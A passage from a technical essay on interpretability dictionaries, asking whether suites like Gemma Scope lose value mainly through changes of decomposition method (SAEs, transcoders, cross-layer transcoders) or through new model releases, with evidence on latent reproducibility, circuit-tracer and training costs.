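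Kim and colleagues screened nine models for compatibility with Llama and found five unsuitable, including Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B. They tested whether a simple linear map could match activations from the same text across two models. The map succeeded at least 98% of the time for the four models they kept and less than 5% of the time for the others. This makes it doubtful that users could transfer a suite to whichever model they choose next.

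The study also trained its SAE from scratch in the shared space, so it doesn't show that an existing suite can be moved there. The closest test used the natural language autoencoder that Anthropic's researchers had released for Qwen2.5-7B. Kim and colleagues translated other models' activations into that model's space and left the autoencoder unchanged. A classifier then used the resulting descriptions to sort the texts into nine kinds. It was right 85 to 94% of the time, compared with 95% for Qwen2.5-7B itself. For OLMo, it recognised only 6% of the texts chosen for their sentiment, though it did well on the other eight kinds. A probe in the shared space could still detect sentiment from OLMo's activations, so the information was lost in the later translation or in the description.

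### Open and closed models

Researchers don't have to move a suite to a new model if the old one is still good enough for their work. Once a developer has released a model's weights, other people can keep copies and run them even after a newer version comes out. Gupte and colleagues worked with GPT-2 six years after its release. Borobia and colleagues were using the Gemma 2 SAEs in March 2026, about 20 months after Google DeepMind published them, alongside SAEs for Gemma 3. An open model can therefore fall behind the current generation without ever becoming unavailable.

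With a closed model, the developer controls both the weights and the dictionaries. The best-known case is Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, which Templeton and colleagues described in *Scaling Monosemanticity* in May 2024. The largest had about 34 million latents, all for one middle layer of the model. Anthropic published the paper with an online browser of latents and example passages, and briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge latent amplified. It did not release the dictionaries or the model's weights.

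Outside researchers never had a working suite for the model, but they could test the published claims against its behaviour until Anthropic retired it in July 2025.

The retirement is therefore a weaker example of a model change destroying a suite than it first appears. Anthropic's researchers should still be able to run the SAEs, and most of the loss to outsiders came from the model being closed from the start. Outsiders can still use the published record for ideas about what to look for in other models.

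### When the model is too old for the question

An open model can also remain available but be unsuitable for the research someone wants to do. Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer and backtrack when an approach fails. Gemma 2 came out before training for this was common and was not built to do it. The dictionaries in the first Gemma Scope still work as well as they did in 2024, but the model they run on is unsuitable for a researcher who wants to explain how a model reasons over thousands of tokens.

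FVU cannot detect this loss, because the reconstructions are as good as before. A better decomposition method wouldn't help, because new transcoders for Gemma 2 would describe the same model with the same missing behaviour. The loss comes entirely from the model and affects only some tasks.

However, older models may contain some of the ingredients of reasoning. Galichin and colleagues cite Ward and colleagues, who found a direction in base models connected with backtracking, or abandoning one line of reasoning for another. Training a model to reason makes it use this direction more. A suite for a base model could therefore help researchers study where backtracking comes from, but not what triggers it in a finished reasoning model.

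Researchers could also train an older open model to reason and then run its existing suite on the result. Evidence from chat models suggests that many reconstructions would stay accurate. But Galichin and colleagues list reasoning among the behaviours they have yet to test, and drift could be worse after heavier training. Researchers would need to recheck the labels, and would be studying a small model's imitation of reasoning rather than the systems that first interested them in it.

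Sometimes a new kind of model requires changes to the training procedure as well. To train SAEs for diffusion language models, Wang and colleagues had to choose between activations at masked positions and at visible ones, a choice that doesn't arise in models that write from left to right. They trained separate SAEs on each kind. Researchers already used the same decomposition method on ordinary language models, but the new models still needed new dictionaries.

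## What keeps its value after a change of method

A team that keeps its model but adopts a new decomposition method still has its stored activations, training code, dictionaries, labels and software, and the papers people wrote using them. Some of these remain nearly as useful as before, while others are close to worthless.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in 2025, used code from the first Gemma Scope but was built for newer models, so whatever it reused had outlasted a change of model as well as a change of method. The software library circuit-tracer, released the same year, brought attribution graphs to a model that already had dictionaries, so it is a cleaner test of a change in method alone.

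### What Gemma Scope 2 contains

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. It covers ten models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues report storing about 110 petabytes of data to produce it, roughly five times as much as for the first suite, and training over a trillion parameters.

| Dictionaries | Gemma 3 sizes | Layers | Latents per dictionary |
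|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs at three sites | All five | Every layer | 16K and 262K |
| Transcoders, with and without a skip connection | All five | Every layer | 16K and 262K |
| More SAEs, in a wider range of widths | All five | Four selected layers | 16K to 262K, and 1M on the residual stream |
| More transcoders, in a wider range of widths | All five | Four selected layers | 16K to 262K |
| Crosscoders | All five | Four layers together | 66K to 1M |
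| CLTs | 270M and 1B only | All layers together | 262K and 524K |

Each crosscoder works on the residual stream at four layers. A latent reads from one of those layers and helps reconstruct the stream there and at the later ones. The team trained CLTs only for the two smallest models, probably because a CLT's extra decoders require so many computing resources in deeper models.

The team had already given SAE research lower priority, and Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats this. But the team still trained SAEs at three sites in every layer, and it recommends them for a different job from the transcoders:

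- For finding latents connected with a behaviour, steering the model, or examining a direction found by a supervised method such as a probe, it recommends residual-stream SAEs from the four selected layers. A dictionary with 262K latents, of which 30 to 60 are active, should suit most people.
- For circuits and attribution graphs, it recommends the transcoders trained on every layer, with the skip connection. Wider dictionaries give richer graphs, but the compute needed can grow so much that 16K latents may be the better choice.

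The advice on circuits favours per-layer transcoders, even though the suite includes cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). McDougall and colleagues found that CLTs produced sparser graphs than per-layer transcoders in a test on Gemma 3 1B, as Anthropic had found earlier. But the suite has no CLTs for the 4B, 12B or 27B models.

### Stored activations and training code

The activations that a team stores for its SAEs can contain almost everything a transcoder needs. A transcoder needs matching pairs of MLP inputs and outputs. The input is the residual stream just before the MLP adds to it, after a normalisation step. Rearranging the equation for a layer gives

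$$h'_\ell = h_\ell - \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

A team that saved the stream after the layer and the MLP's output can recover the stream before the MLP by subtraction. If the stream was $(5, 2)$ after the layer and the MLP's output was $(1, -1)$, the stream was $(4, 3)$ before the MLP. The team can then apply the layer's normalisation without running the rest of the model.

This works only if the files list the same tokens in the same order. Training code shuffles activations, and a team that shuffled each site separately would have lost the pairing between sites. A CLT is more demanding because it needs the same tokens at every layer.

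Storing activations also costs money every day, but the first Gemma Scope team calculated that storing them for up to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. If the price of storage is proportional to time, storage would stay cheaper for at least 1,000 days, but this only helps someone who still wants to train dictionaries on the same model. Outsiders benefit less because Google DeepMind releases the dictionaries but not the activations used to train them.

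The training code kept more of its value. McDougall and colleagues adapted the codebase that Lieberum and Varma had designed for the original SAEs, along with the first suite's tutorial. They largely kept the earlier training procedure, including how it shuffled activations and divided single-layer dictionaries among chips.

Most of the changes they describe for single-layer dictionaries concern the loss function. The earlier JumpReLU penalty did not let researchers choose the number of active latents in advance, so the new one adds a cost for missing a target $L_0^\star$:

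$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\big(\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2.$$

With a target of 50, a token with 40 or 60 active latents adds $\lambda \times \tfrac{2}{50} \times 100 = 4\lambda$ to the loss, and a token with exactly 50 adds nothing. The team also used Matryoshka training and penalised latents that were active too often, which eliminated those active on more than 10% of tokens. Changes like these don't require rebuilding the system that stores and loads the data.

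Switching from SAEs to transcoders needs little new code either. *DifFRACT* used the same architecture and training setup for both.

Multi-layer dictionaries required much more engineering. The arithmetic in a straightforward implementation grows with the square of the number of layers. Gemma Scope 2 reduced this to roughly linear growth with code that skips inactive latents, and it also had to split the decoder across many chips. The old code was therefore a good basis for per-layer transcoders but covered only part of what a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs.

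### Building multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones

Trained single-layer dictionaries can give a multi-layer dictionary of the matching kind a head start in training. McDougall and colleagues initialized their crosscoders and CLTs from such dictionaries instead of random weights. However, a trained SAE cannot simply be converted into a transcoder.

They first tried copying some latents from each layer and joining them together. Matryoshka training helped with the choice, because it tends to put the most generally useful latents at the front of a dictionary's list. But a model often carries the same concept through many layers, so the combined dictionary contained many near-copies. The team then developed a procedure to avoid them:

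1. Start with the dictionary for the earliest layer and take latents from the front of its list.
2. For each latent taken, multiply its decoder vector with the encoder vectors of the latents in later layers. A high result means that the later latent responds strongly to what the earlier one writes.
3. Mark the later latents that match best, so that nobody picks them.
4. Move to the next layer and take latents from the front of its list, skipping the marked ones. Repeat until the last layer.
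5. Train the combined dictionary. At first, allow about as many active latents as the chosen latents had in their original dictionaries. Then lower the target over 50,000 steps.

Suppose an early dictionary begins with latents for French cities and the past tense. A later one begins with French cities, legal contracts, the past tense and irony, in that order. Taking the first two from each would give four latents but only three concepts, because French cities would appear twice. The new procedure skips the later dictionary's latents for French cities and the past tense, because they match the early ones. It takes legal contracts and irony instead, so the combined dictionary starts with four different concepts.

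The procedure reduced training time for multi-layer dictionaries, although McDougall and colleagues give no figure. They also tracked the cosine similarity between one crosscoder's decoder vectors and their starting values during training. It fell but stayed fairly high, which they take as a sign that the single-layer latents were good approximations of what the crosscoder needed.

That conclusion is plausible, but the measurement alone only weakly supports it, because rarely active latents may have stayed near their starting point, as in the pruning study. A crosscoder trained from random weights would have shown how much movement to expect.

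The crosscoder in this test started from SAEs, and both kinds of dictionary reconstruct the residual stream. A CLT predicts MLP outputs, so its single-layer counterparts are transcoders. Someone who already has SAEs can therefore save compute when training a crosscoder, but this test gives no evidence that the SAEs would help train a CLT.

### Old transcoders in circuit-tracer

Anthropic originally made attribution graphs only for its own models. In May 2025 it released circuit-tracer, a library that generates them for open models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library as Anthropic Fellows, and Decode Research built the version on Neuronpedia. At release, the examples covered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The Gemma graphs used transcoders from the first Gemma Scope, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

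These transcoders had been a small part of the 2024 suite and had looked disappointing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the Gemma Scope team found their trade-off between sparsity and accuracy strictly worse than that of SAEs on MLP outputs at six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Ten months later, people outside Anthropic could use them to draw a graph for Gemma in seconds. The change of method made the transcoders more valuable, although their weights and test scores had not changed.

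Two weeks after the release, Gemma 2 2B was still the only model for which Neuronpedia could draw graphs on demand. Users had already made almost 5,000 of them, as Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, reports. Support for more dictionaries followed:

| Date | Dictionaries available for circuit-tracer |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B |
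| August 2025 | CLTs for the same two models |
| November 2025 | Per-layer transcoders for Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B |
| May 2026 | Per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 from 270M to 27B, and a CLT for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B |

Lin (2025) announced the August additions in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) list the November additions in *circuit-tracer*, although Neuronpedia could already draw graphs for Qwen3 4B in August. The last row comes from the *circuit-tracer* page on the Python package index, where an outside developer publishes a version of the library.

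A change of method can increase the value of an old model as well as reduce the value of old dictionaries. Researchers trained two CLTs for Gemma 2 2B, with 426,000 and 2.5 million latents, when the model was about a year old, because the new method made it worth studying again.

The package still loads the 2024 transcoders rather than the newer CLTs when a user asks for "gemma" without giving further details. This doesn't show that the older set is better, since people often leave a default alone. CLTs are harder to train, but someone has already trained them for Gemma 2 2B, so a user only has to download them and learn to use them.

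### Labels, libraries and hosting

A new dictionary needs new labels, but the programs that write them work on any latent, and old latents can also get better labels. Attribution graphs made the need for better labels more urgent, because many latents in a graph matter for the word they make the model predict, while older labels mostly described the words that activated them.

Lin describes a latent at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B that one of the older labelling methods labelled "citation numbers". In its strongest examples, the next token was always the number 8. The new method, which gives the labelling model a list of the tokens that come next, labelled the latent "say 8". Neuronpedia ran this method on the Gemma Scope transcoders for layers 16 to 25 and uses the results in its graphs. The labels improved without the dictionaries being retrained.

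Libraries are also fairly easy to adapt. circuit-tracer runs on TransformerLens and NNSight, two existing libraries for reading and changing a model's activations. Hanna and colleagues ask users who want to add a set of transcoders to upload the weights, a file specifying where each transcoder reads and writes, and the passages that activate each latent most. Some sets also need a short function to load them.

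SAELens, a library for training and loading SAEs, can also load the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, according to the model card by McDougall and colleagues. Neuronpedia reported in 2026 that SAELens had added a benchmark with 16,000 artificial features whose true values are known, and that circuit-tracer had added support for TopK transcoders trained by researchers at Meta.

Neuronpedia has outlasted several changes of method. By August 2026, it was hosting the Gemma 2 CLTs and natural language autoencoders alongside tools for older SAEs. A website that can store latents, example passages and labels needs only modest changes to support a new kind of dictionary. Neuronpedia can also display graphs made outside circuit-tracer, such as one Goodfire uploaded for GPT-2 Small.

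### Which findings survive

Many published results concern one particular latent, and finding its counterpart in a new dictionary is already difficult when the method stays the same.

#### The same SAE with another seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one MLP of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed for their initial weights differed.

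The latents in an SAE have no natural order, so latent 500 in one SAE need not correspond to latent 500 in another. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other, maximizing the average similarity. They did this once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

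By this measure, the SAEs shared 42% of their latents. In a larger test on Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30%. Overlap was lower for wider dictionaries and those with more active latents, and it increased with longer training. ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK SAEs, so a newer design can make a suite's latents less repeatable.

Even across nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these latents were easy to label. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another SAE had a similarity of 0.10. A researcher who published a finding about this latent would probably have trouble reproducing it with another SAE.

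Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that all the SAEs in the first Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Latents from different layers of that suite may therefore look more alike than they would with independent seeds. McDougall and colleagues included dictionaries with different seeds in Gemma Scope 2, for one combination of width and sparsity at the four selected layers. Users can check whether a latent reappears across those seeds before building a result on it.

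#### Stable latents and shared spaces

A larger experiment had more encouraging results. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared. Most latents were in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group was in almost none. The average chance of reappearing was about 75%, much higher than 42%, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and site, a narrower dictionary, and a less strict test that compared only decoder vectors.

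Switching off stable latents also did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than switching off unstable ones. This was true even though the researchers switched off four unstable latents for every stable one, to make up for the unstable latents being active less often.

The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A published finding about a grammatical construction or a broad topic is therefore more likely to hold after retraining than one about part of a word.

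Even unstable latents may contain something repeatable. Imagine that one SAE uses three directions along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another uses

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2).$$

Each of these directions has a cosine similarity of at most 0.67 with any axis, so no latents match at a threshold of 0.7. But both sets of directions span the same space, which the two SAEs divide differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, where unstable latents from different runs lay in similar subspaces. A result about the whole group of latents might still hold even if the individual latents have no match.

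They also pooled latents from several runs and built new SAEs from the latents most likely to reappear. After brief further training, these SAEs explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones. A suite's makers could use this approach to provide more repeatable latents, but they would first have to train several versions of each dictionary.

#### SAEs of different sizes

Changing an SAE's width can remove a latent altogether. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* compares SAEs of different sizes by moving latents from a larger one into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

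One pair of SAEs for GPT-2 had 768 and 1,536 latents. The larger SAE had a latent for the phrase "make sure", but the nearest latents in the smaller one had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. In all, 657 latents in the larger SAE had no close counterpart in the smaller one.

Larger SAEs can also combine concepts that smaller ones keep apart. A small SAE might describe coloured shapes with three latents for colours and three for shapes. A larger one might have nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape. It could then represent a blue square with one active latent instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty. A finding about the small SAE's "blue" latent would not carry over to any single latent in the larger one. The paper recommends trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

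Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same latent. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) points out that two latents can match in one respect, such as their decoder directions, but differ in when they are active, how they affect the model's output or how people describe them. Whether two latents match can also depend on the text used for the comparison.

#### From SAE latents to transcoder latents

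Matching an SAE latent directly to a transcoder latent is harder because a transcoder latent may read one thing from the residual stream and write another. For example, a latent that reads "Dallas" and writes "Texas" has no obvious single counterpart in an SAE.

*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) uses SAEs to describe both roles. It takes one SAE from the side where the transcoder reads and another from the side where it writes. If a transcoder latent has the encoder vector $\mathbf{r}$ and decoder vector $\mathbf{w}$, the natural scores for its connections to SAE latents $a$ and $b$ are

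$$\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d}_a^{\mathrm{src}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{e}_b^{\mathrm{tgt}}\cdot\mathbf{w},$$

where $\mathbf{d}_a^{\mathrm{src}}$ is the direction in which SAE latent $a$ writes and $\mathbf{e}_b^{\mathrm{tgt}}$ is the direction to which SAE latent $b$ responds. High scores for "Dallas" and "Texas" would suggest what the transcoder latent does. The paper distinguishes these possible connections from the ones a model actually uses on a given input.

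This lets researchers use old SAE labels to describe transcoders. But it translates latents without matching them one to one, so it does not show that a result about an SAE latent will hold for any particular transcoder latent.

#### Findings about the model

Results that describe the model's behaviour are more likely to survive a change of method, because other researchers can test them without the original latents. Anthropic found that its own models answer "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" through an intermediate step for Texas. Hanna and colleagues found the same step in Gemma 2 2B, using one of the new CLTs. When they suppressed the Texas latents and strongly amplified latents for California, the most likely answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

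Amplifying California might produce Sacramento even if the model did not normally use a Texas step. Lin describes a test on Neuronpedia that avoids this problem. Suppressing only the Texas latents made the model answer "Albany", the capital of New York rather than Texas. Suppressing the latents for "capital" instead made it answer "Texas".

Hanna and colleagues also reproduced Anthropic's finding that models represent the language of an answer separately from its content, this time using the 2024 Gemma Scope transcoders. Given a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, Gemma 2 2B normally continued in Spanish, but it continued in English when the researchers suppressed the Spanish latents. Both findings therefore held for another company's model and with dictionaries that Anthropic had not used, although the researchers chose and grouped the latents by hand.

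GPT-2's mechanism for completing a range of years is a useful comparison because the model stayed the same while the methods changed. A 2023 study examined neurons, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* then used ordinary transcoders, and Goodfire later used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). The general result held up, but the list of parts did not. Goodfire suggests that different kinds of dictionary may divide the mechanism differently.

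### Use of SAEs in 2026

SAEs were still common in research papers in 2026, more than a year after Google DeepMind made them a lower priority. Researchers used the Gemma Scope SAEs that year to steer Gemma 2 and to study how pruning affects a model. Others trained new SAEs for diffusion language models and for a space shared by several models.

However, many of the 2026 papers study SAEs themselves. Gerasimov and colleagues examined how repeatable the latents are, and other teams tested whether trained SAEs beat partly random ones. These papers show that researchers still think SAEs are worth studying, but not that SAEs are the best tool for problems outside SAE research. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* is better evidence of practical value because it uses SAE latents to make another tool readable.

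Papers also give an incomplete picture of how companies use these tools internally. For example, Anthropic tried SAEs in its 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they did no better than a simple steering vector. McDougall and colleagues say the first Gemma Scope helped research on hallucination, secret knowledge in models and training safer models, but they do not compare its SAEs with other tools.

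Usage figures are hard to interpret as well. Neuronpedia reached a record of 100,000 automated requests a day in June 2025, but that figure covers the whole site, and one program can make thousands of requests. The count of nearly 5,000 attribution graphs is more specific, but those graphs used transcoders rather than SAEs. Neither figure measures how many people still chose an SAE when they had an alternative.

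Google DeepMind said that ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, would replace the first suite's 2024 dictionaries with Gemma Scope 2 in its teaching material. Students will still learn about SAEs, but with newer dictionaries on a newer model.

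## Whether method change is the main cause of lost value

The claim that suites lose value mainly because methods change, rather than because models do, depends on four others:

1. Researchers replace their methods at least as often as their models.
2. A change of method removes more of a suite's value than a change of model.
3. The losses people have seen so far came from changes of method.
4. The suites had substantial value to lose.

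Method changes can be rare and still be the main cause of lost value if each one removes enough, so both their frequency and the size of each loss matter. If the suites were never worth much, there is little loss to explain.

### Gemma models, methods and suites since 2024

Gemma is the best model family for testing these claims, because Google has released four generations of it since 2024 and Google DeepMind has built suites for two of them. Google released the first Gemma on 21 February 2024 (Google, *Gemma releases*, 2024). TechTarget, a technology news site, gives dates for Gemma 2 and dates Gemma 3 to 10 March 2025, but Google's developer guide, *Introducing Gemma 3* (Sanseviero and Schmid, 2025), has the date 12 March. Gemma 4 followed in four sizes on 2 April 2026 (9to5Google, *Google announces open Gemma 4 model with Apache 2.0 license*, 2026), and Google added a fifth size in June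 (Lacombe and Martins, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, 2026).

| Date | Models | Methods and tools | Suites and dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2024 | Gemma 2B and 7B | | |
| 27 June 2024 | Gemma 2 9B and 27B | | |
| 31 July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU SAEs and transcoders already in use | Gemma Scope, for Gemma 2 |
| March 2025 | Gemma 3 (12 March) | CLTs; Google DeepMind's probing results | |
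| May 2025 | | circuit-tracer | A new use for the 2024 transcoders |
| August 2025 | | | CLTs for Gemma 2 2B |
| 19 December 2025 | | | Gemma Scope 2, for Gemma 3 |
| 2 April 2026 | Gemma 4, four sizes | | |
| May 2026 | | Natural language autoencoders | Independent SAEs for Gemma 4 31B (online by May) |
| 3 June 2026 | Gemma 4 12B | | |
| October 2026 | | A large comparison of transcoders with neurons | |
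| November 2026 | | Another revision of the CLT | |

Gemma 3, the paper on cross-layer transcoders and Google DeepMind's post on probing all appeared within three weeks of one another in March 2025. If a team stopped using the first Gemma Scope that spring, the date alone can't show whether it wanted a newer model, a better tool for circuits or a simple probe.

In December 2025, method change and model change again became hard to separate as causes. Google DeepMind included crosscoders and CLTs in a suite for the first time, but only for Gemma 3, so a researcher who wanted the suite's crosscoders had to change models.

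Two other dates make it easier to separate the effects of a new method from those of a new model. In August 2025, only the method changed, because users of Gemma 2 2B got CLTs for the model they already had. The release of Gemma 4 in April 2026 changed the model without introducing a new kind of dictionary.

#### Dictionaries for Gemma 4

Google DeepMind does not appear to have released a suite for any Gemma model that came out after Gemma Scope 2. In August 2026, Google's *Gemma Scope* page listed suites only for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Gemma Scope 2 also leaves out Gemma 3n, the version for mobile devices described in Google's *Introducing Gemma 3n*.

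Individuals have partly filled the gap for Gemma 4:

- Kruger, in *60 Layers of Interpretability*, offers an SAE with 43,008 latents for each of the 60 layers of Gemma 4 31B. The set has labels for 50 latents per layer, or 3,000 of about 2.6 million.
- A developer who publishes as rhizomatous, in *gemma-loupe*, offers one SAE for each of the 35 text layers of Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest model. Training used 1 billion tokens of English web text, compared with 4 to 16 billion for each SAE in the first Gemma Scope. The set includes example passages but no labels.
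- *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* covers the same small model. Its entry for layer 8 gives an average of 1,151 active latents per token, while Gemma Scope 2's SAEs aim for between 10 and 150. Nobody can easily read a description with over a thousand parts.

Kruger's set comes closest to a full suite, since it has labels and scores for how well those labels hold up. None of the three replaces what Google DeepMind built for Gemma 3. All three contain only SAEs, so they don't help someone who needs transcoders.

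### How often methods and models change

The gaps between Gemma generations have grown from about four months to eight and a half and then to nearly thirteen, with an average of a little over eight months. Google DeepMind's documentation site, *Google Gemma Open Models*, still presented Gemma 4 first in late November 2026.

Revisions to an existing method do the least harm to a suite, but counting every one makes methods appear to change faster. Researchers produced half a dozen SAE designs in roughly a year and a half, and in November 2026 *Cross-Layer TopK* added another version of the CLT.

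A better count includes only the changes that gave people a reason to replace their dictionaries, and treats each task separately. For tracing circuits, there were arguably three between February 2024 and November 2026 (transcoders, CLTs and the return to neurons), or one every eleven months. For detecting a known concept, the better tool was the linear probe, which is older than any of the suites. For steering, the main competitors were prompting and simple steering vectors, which aren't new either. For finding concepts nobody has named, natural language autoencoders may be the first serious rival to SAEs, and they arrived only in 2026.

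Methods therefore change almost as often as Gemma generations for circuits, and less often for the other tasks.

A new Gemma model matters only to people who switch to it, and many don't. In October 2026, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* still used the 2024 Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, two generations behind. People are slow to adopt new methods too. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, published a year after the CLT paper, traces circuits with per-layer transcoders and points out that cross-layer ones aren't required. Counting only actual switches would lower the rates of both model change and method change, but nobody has counted the switches.

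Looking at Gemma alone also understates how often researchers have a new model to choose from, because Qwen and Llama models also have dictionaries. The evidence for the claim about frequency is therefore weak outside circuit tracing.

### How much value each change removes

When the model changes, a dictionary can lose nearly all of its direct use or very little, depending on how closely the two models are related. The effect of changing the method varies just as much from task to task.

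The best argument that method changes do more harm than new open models is that a better method makes existing dictionaries second-best on every model at once, while a new model doesn't make the old one worse.

A suite usually loses less value when a better decomposition method appears than when users move to a new model. For a safety team auditing Gemma 4, an SAE trained on Gemma 4 may be worse than a transcoder for part of the job, but it is still more useful than even the best transcoder for Gemma 2, which describes the wrong model. Method change is therefore not the main cause of lost value for audits of new models, though it can be for research that can keep using an old one.

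#### Neurons as a rival to transcoders

Transcoder suites now face a method change too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examines 13 open transcoders and finds that many of their latents are near-copies of single MLP neurons. These *neuron features* make up a small part of most dictionaries but are active far more often than other latents. In the late layers of Gemma 3, they account for about 58% of latent activity in the 1B model and 83% in the 27B model. They also make up at least 40% of the late-layer nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders tested, and about 38% for the remaining one.

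A researcher who switches from transcoders to neurons would therefore keep more of her findings than she might expect. If a finding concerns a neuron feature, she can look for the same effect in the matching neuron. The transcoder's label is a good starting point for describing that neuron, although the latent is typically active only about a third as often as the neuron. Findings about other latents are more likely to be lost, because those latents vary more between training runs and have no stable counterpart in the MLP.

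Transcoders still have some advantages over neurons, mostly in early layers and for very specific concepts. Neurons matched or beat all eight transcoders in a test of sparse probing, but they nearly always failed to represent specific two-word phrases. The latent chosen for a phrase responded to it in 75.6% of cases with the transcoder and in almost none with neurons. Neuron graphs also had lower replacement scores than graphs built with Gemma Scope's transcoders at the usual levels of sparsity.

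Every model comes with neurons, so no one has to train them separately. The paper includes a test on the neurons of Gemma 4 26B, for which Google DeepMind has released no transcoders. If graphs made from neurons are good enough, researchers can move to a new model on the day it comes out, without waiting for a suite. The change of method would then also let them change models sooner, and an old suite would lose users to both the new method and newer models.

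#### The price of a replacement

Neither change can cost a suite's user much more than replacing the suite would, which is not a lot for small models. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained SAEs and transcoders with 40,960 latents on every layer of Gemma 3 4B, at about seven hours per layer on one Nvidia A100 chip. The model has 34 layers, so a full set of either kind would take about 240 chip-hours, or roughly $700 at $3 an hour, not counting labelling or failed runs.

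Gemma Scope 2 already offered both kinds of dictionary for this model when the paper came out, though work on the paper may have started before the suite was released. At this price, some teams will train their own dictionaries even when a suite exists. Replacing the dictionaries and labels for a 27B model would cost much more.

### Which change caused the losses so far

The counterfactual test gives a fairly clear answer for most of the known cases.

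| Suite and task | What happened | Likely cause of the change in value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope SAEs for detecting harmful requests | A linear probe did better on the same model | Method, but the probe was available from the start |
| Gemma Scope SAEs for tracing circuits | Transcoders broke the MLPs into readable parts | Method |
| Gemma Scope transcoders for tracing circuits | circuit-tracer gave them a use, then CLTs for the same model competed with them | Method, first a gain and then a partial loss |
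| SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, for monitoring a public model | Anthropic retired the model | Model |
| Gemma Scope for studying long reasoning | Newer models reason at length and Gemma 2 does not | Model |
| Gemma Scope in the ARENA course | Google DeepMind released newer dictionaries on a newer model | Both |
| Gemma Scope 2 for studying the newest Gemma | Google released Gemma 4 | Model |

Counting the table's rows can't show whether method change is the main cause, because the table includes only cases that people wrote about. Teams seldom publish a post about moving to a new model, while a negative result about a method makes a good paper. The published record therefore probably exaggerates the losses from method changes.

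Google DeepMind's decision to give SAE research lower priority is the strongest evidence that methods are to blame. Smith and colleagues attributed the decision to SAEs' failures on useful tasks, not to the age of Gemma 2, the model they used for their main test. Nothing suggests that the same SAEs would have beaten a probe on Gemma 3.

But the decision was about where to spend research time. Smith and colleagues wrote that it held "for the moment" and that they might return to SAEs if someone made real progress on the main problems. Nine months later, the team released SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3. Google DeepMind's announcement lists the more advanced model family as the first difference from the old suite, ahead of the new kinds of dictionary. If better methods had been the only reason for a new suite, the team could have trained crosscoders and CLTs for Gemma 2 and kept its existing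 SAEs. It trained new SAEs because there was a new model to study.

The people who trained dictionaries for Gemma 4 also chose SAEs, although transcoders had been available for nearly two years. They may have done so for convenience, since SAE software is mature and an SAE needs activations from only one place in the model. Still, SAEs would be an odd choice if the change of method had made them worthless.

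Changes in decomposition method caused the clearest losses in detection and circuit tracing, while work that has to follow the newest system lost value because new models were released. For the first Gemma Scope as a whole, nobody can say which of the two caused the larger loss.

### Whether there was much value to lose

The amount of compute used to train a suite is a poor guide to its value. Google DeepMind used a great deal on Gemma Scope, but Smith and colleagues say that the field's large investment in SAEs made most sense while people hoped SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability. When that hope faded, it became clear that part of the "lost value" had been expected but never existed.

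It helps to split the fall in a suite's estimated value into two parts:

$$V_{\text{hoped}} - V_{\text{now}} = (V_{\text{hoped}} - V_{\text{release}}) + (V_{\text{release}} - V_{\text{now}}).$$

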